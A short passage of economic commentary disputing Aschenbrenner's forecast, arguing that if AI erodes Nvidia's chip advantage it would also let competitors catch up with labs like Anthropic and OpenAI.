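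The most damaging criticism applies even if Aschenbrenner is right about AI progress. According to an analyst cited by 凤凰网, he expects AI to make engineers and intellectual property cheap, and concludes that Nvidia will lose its advantage because others will be able to design equally good chips. But he doesn't apply the same reasoning to the labs. If AI can reproduce Nvidia's chips and software, which took decades to develop, it should also help competitors reproduce Claude.

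Aschenbrenner would probably answer that the leading labs will use their best models to stay ahead. But Google already sells a coding agent about as good as Anthropic's at half the cost per task, and a company with AI that capable could use it to catch up. Faster progress would then make AI far more useful by the end of 2027 without bringing OpenAI and Anthropic $1 trillion a year in revenue.
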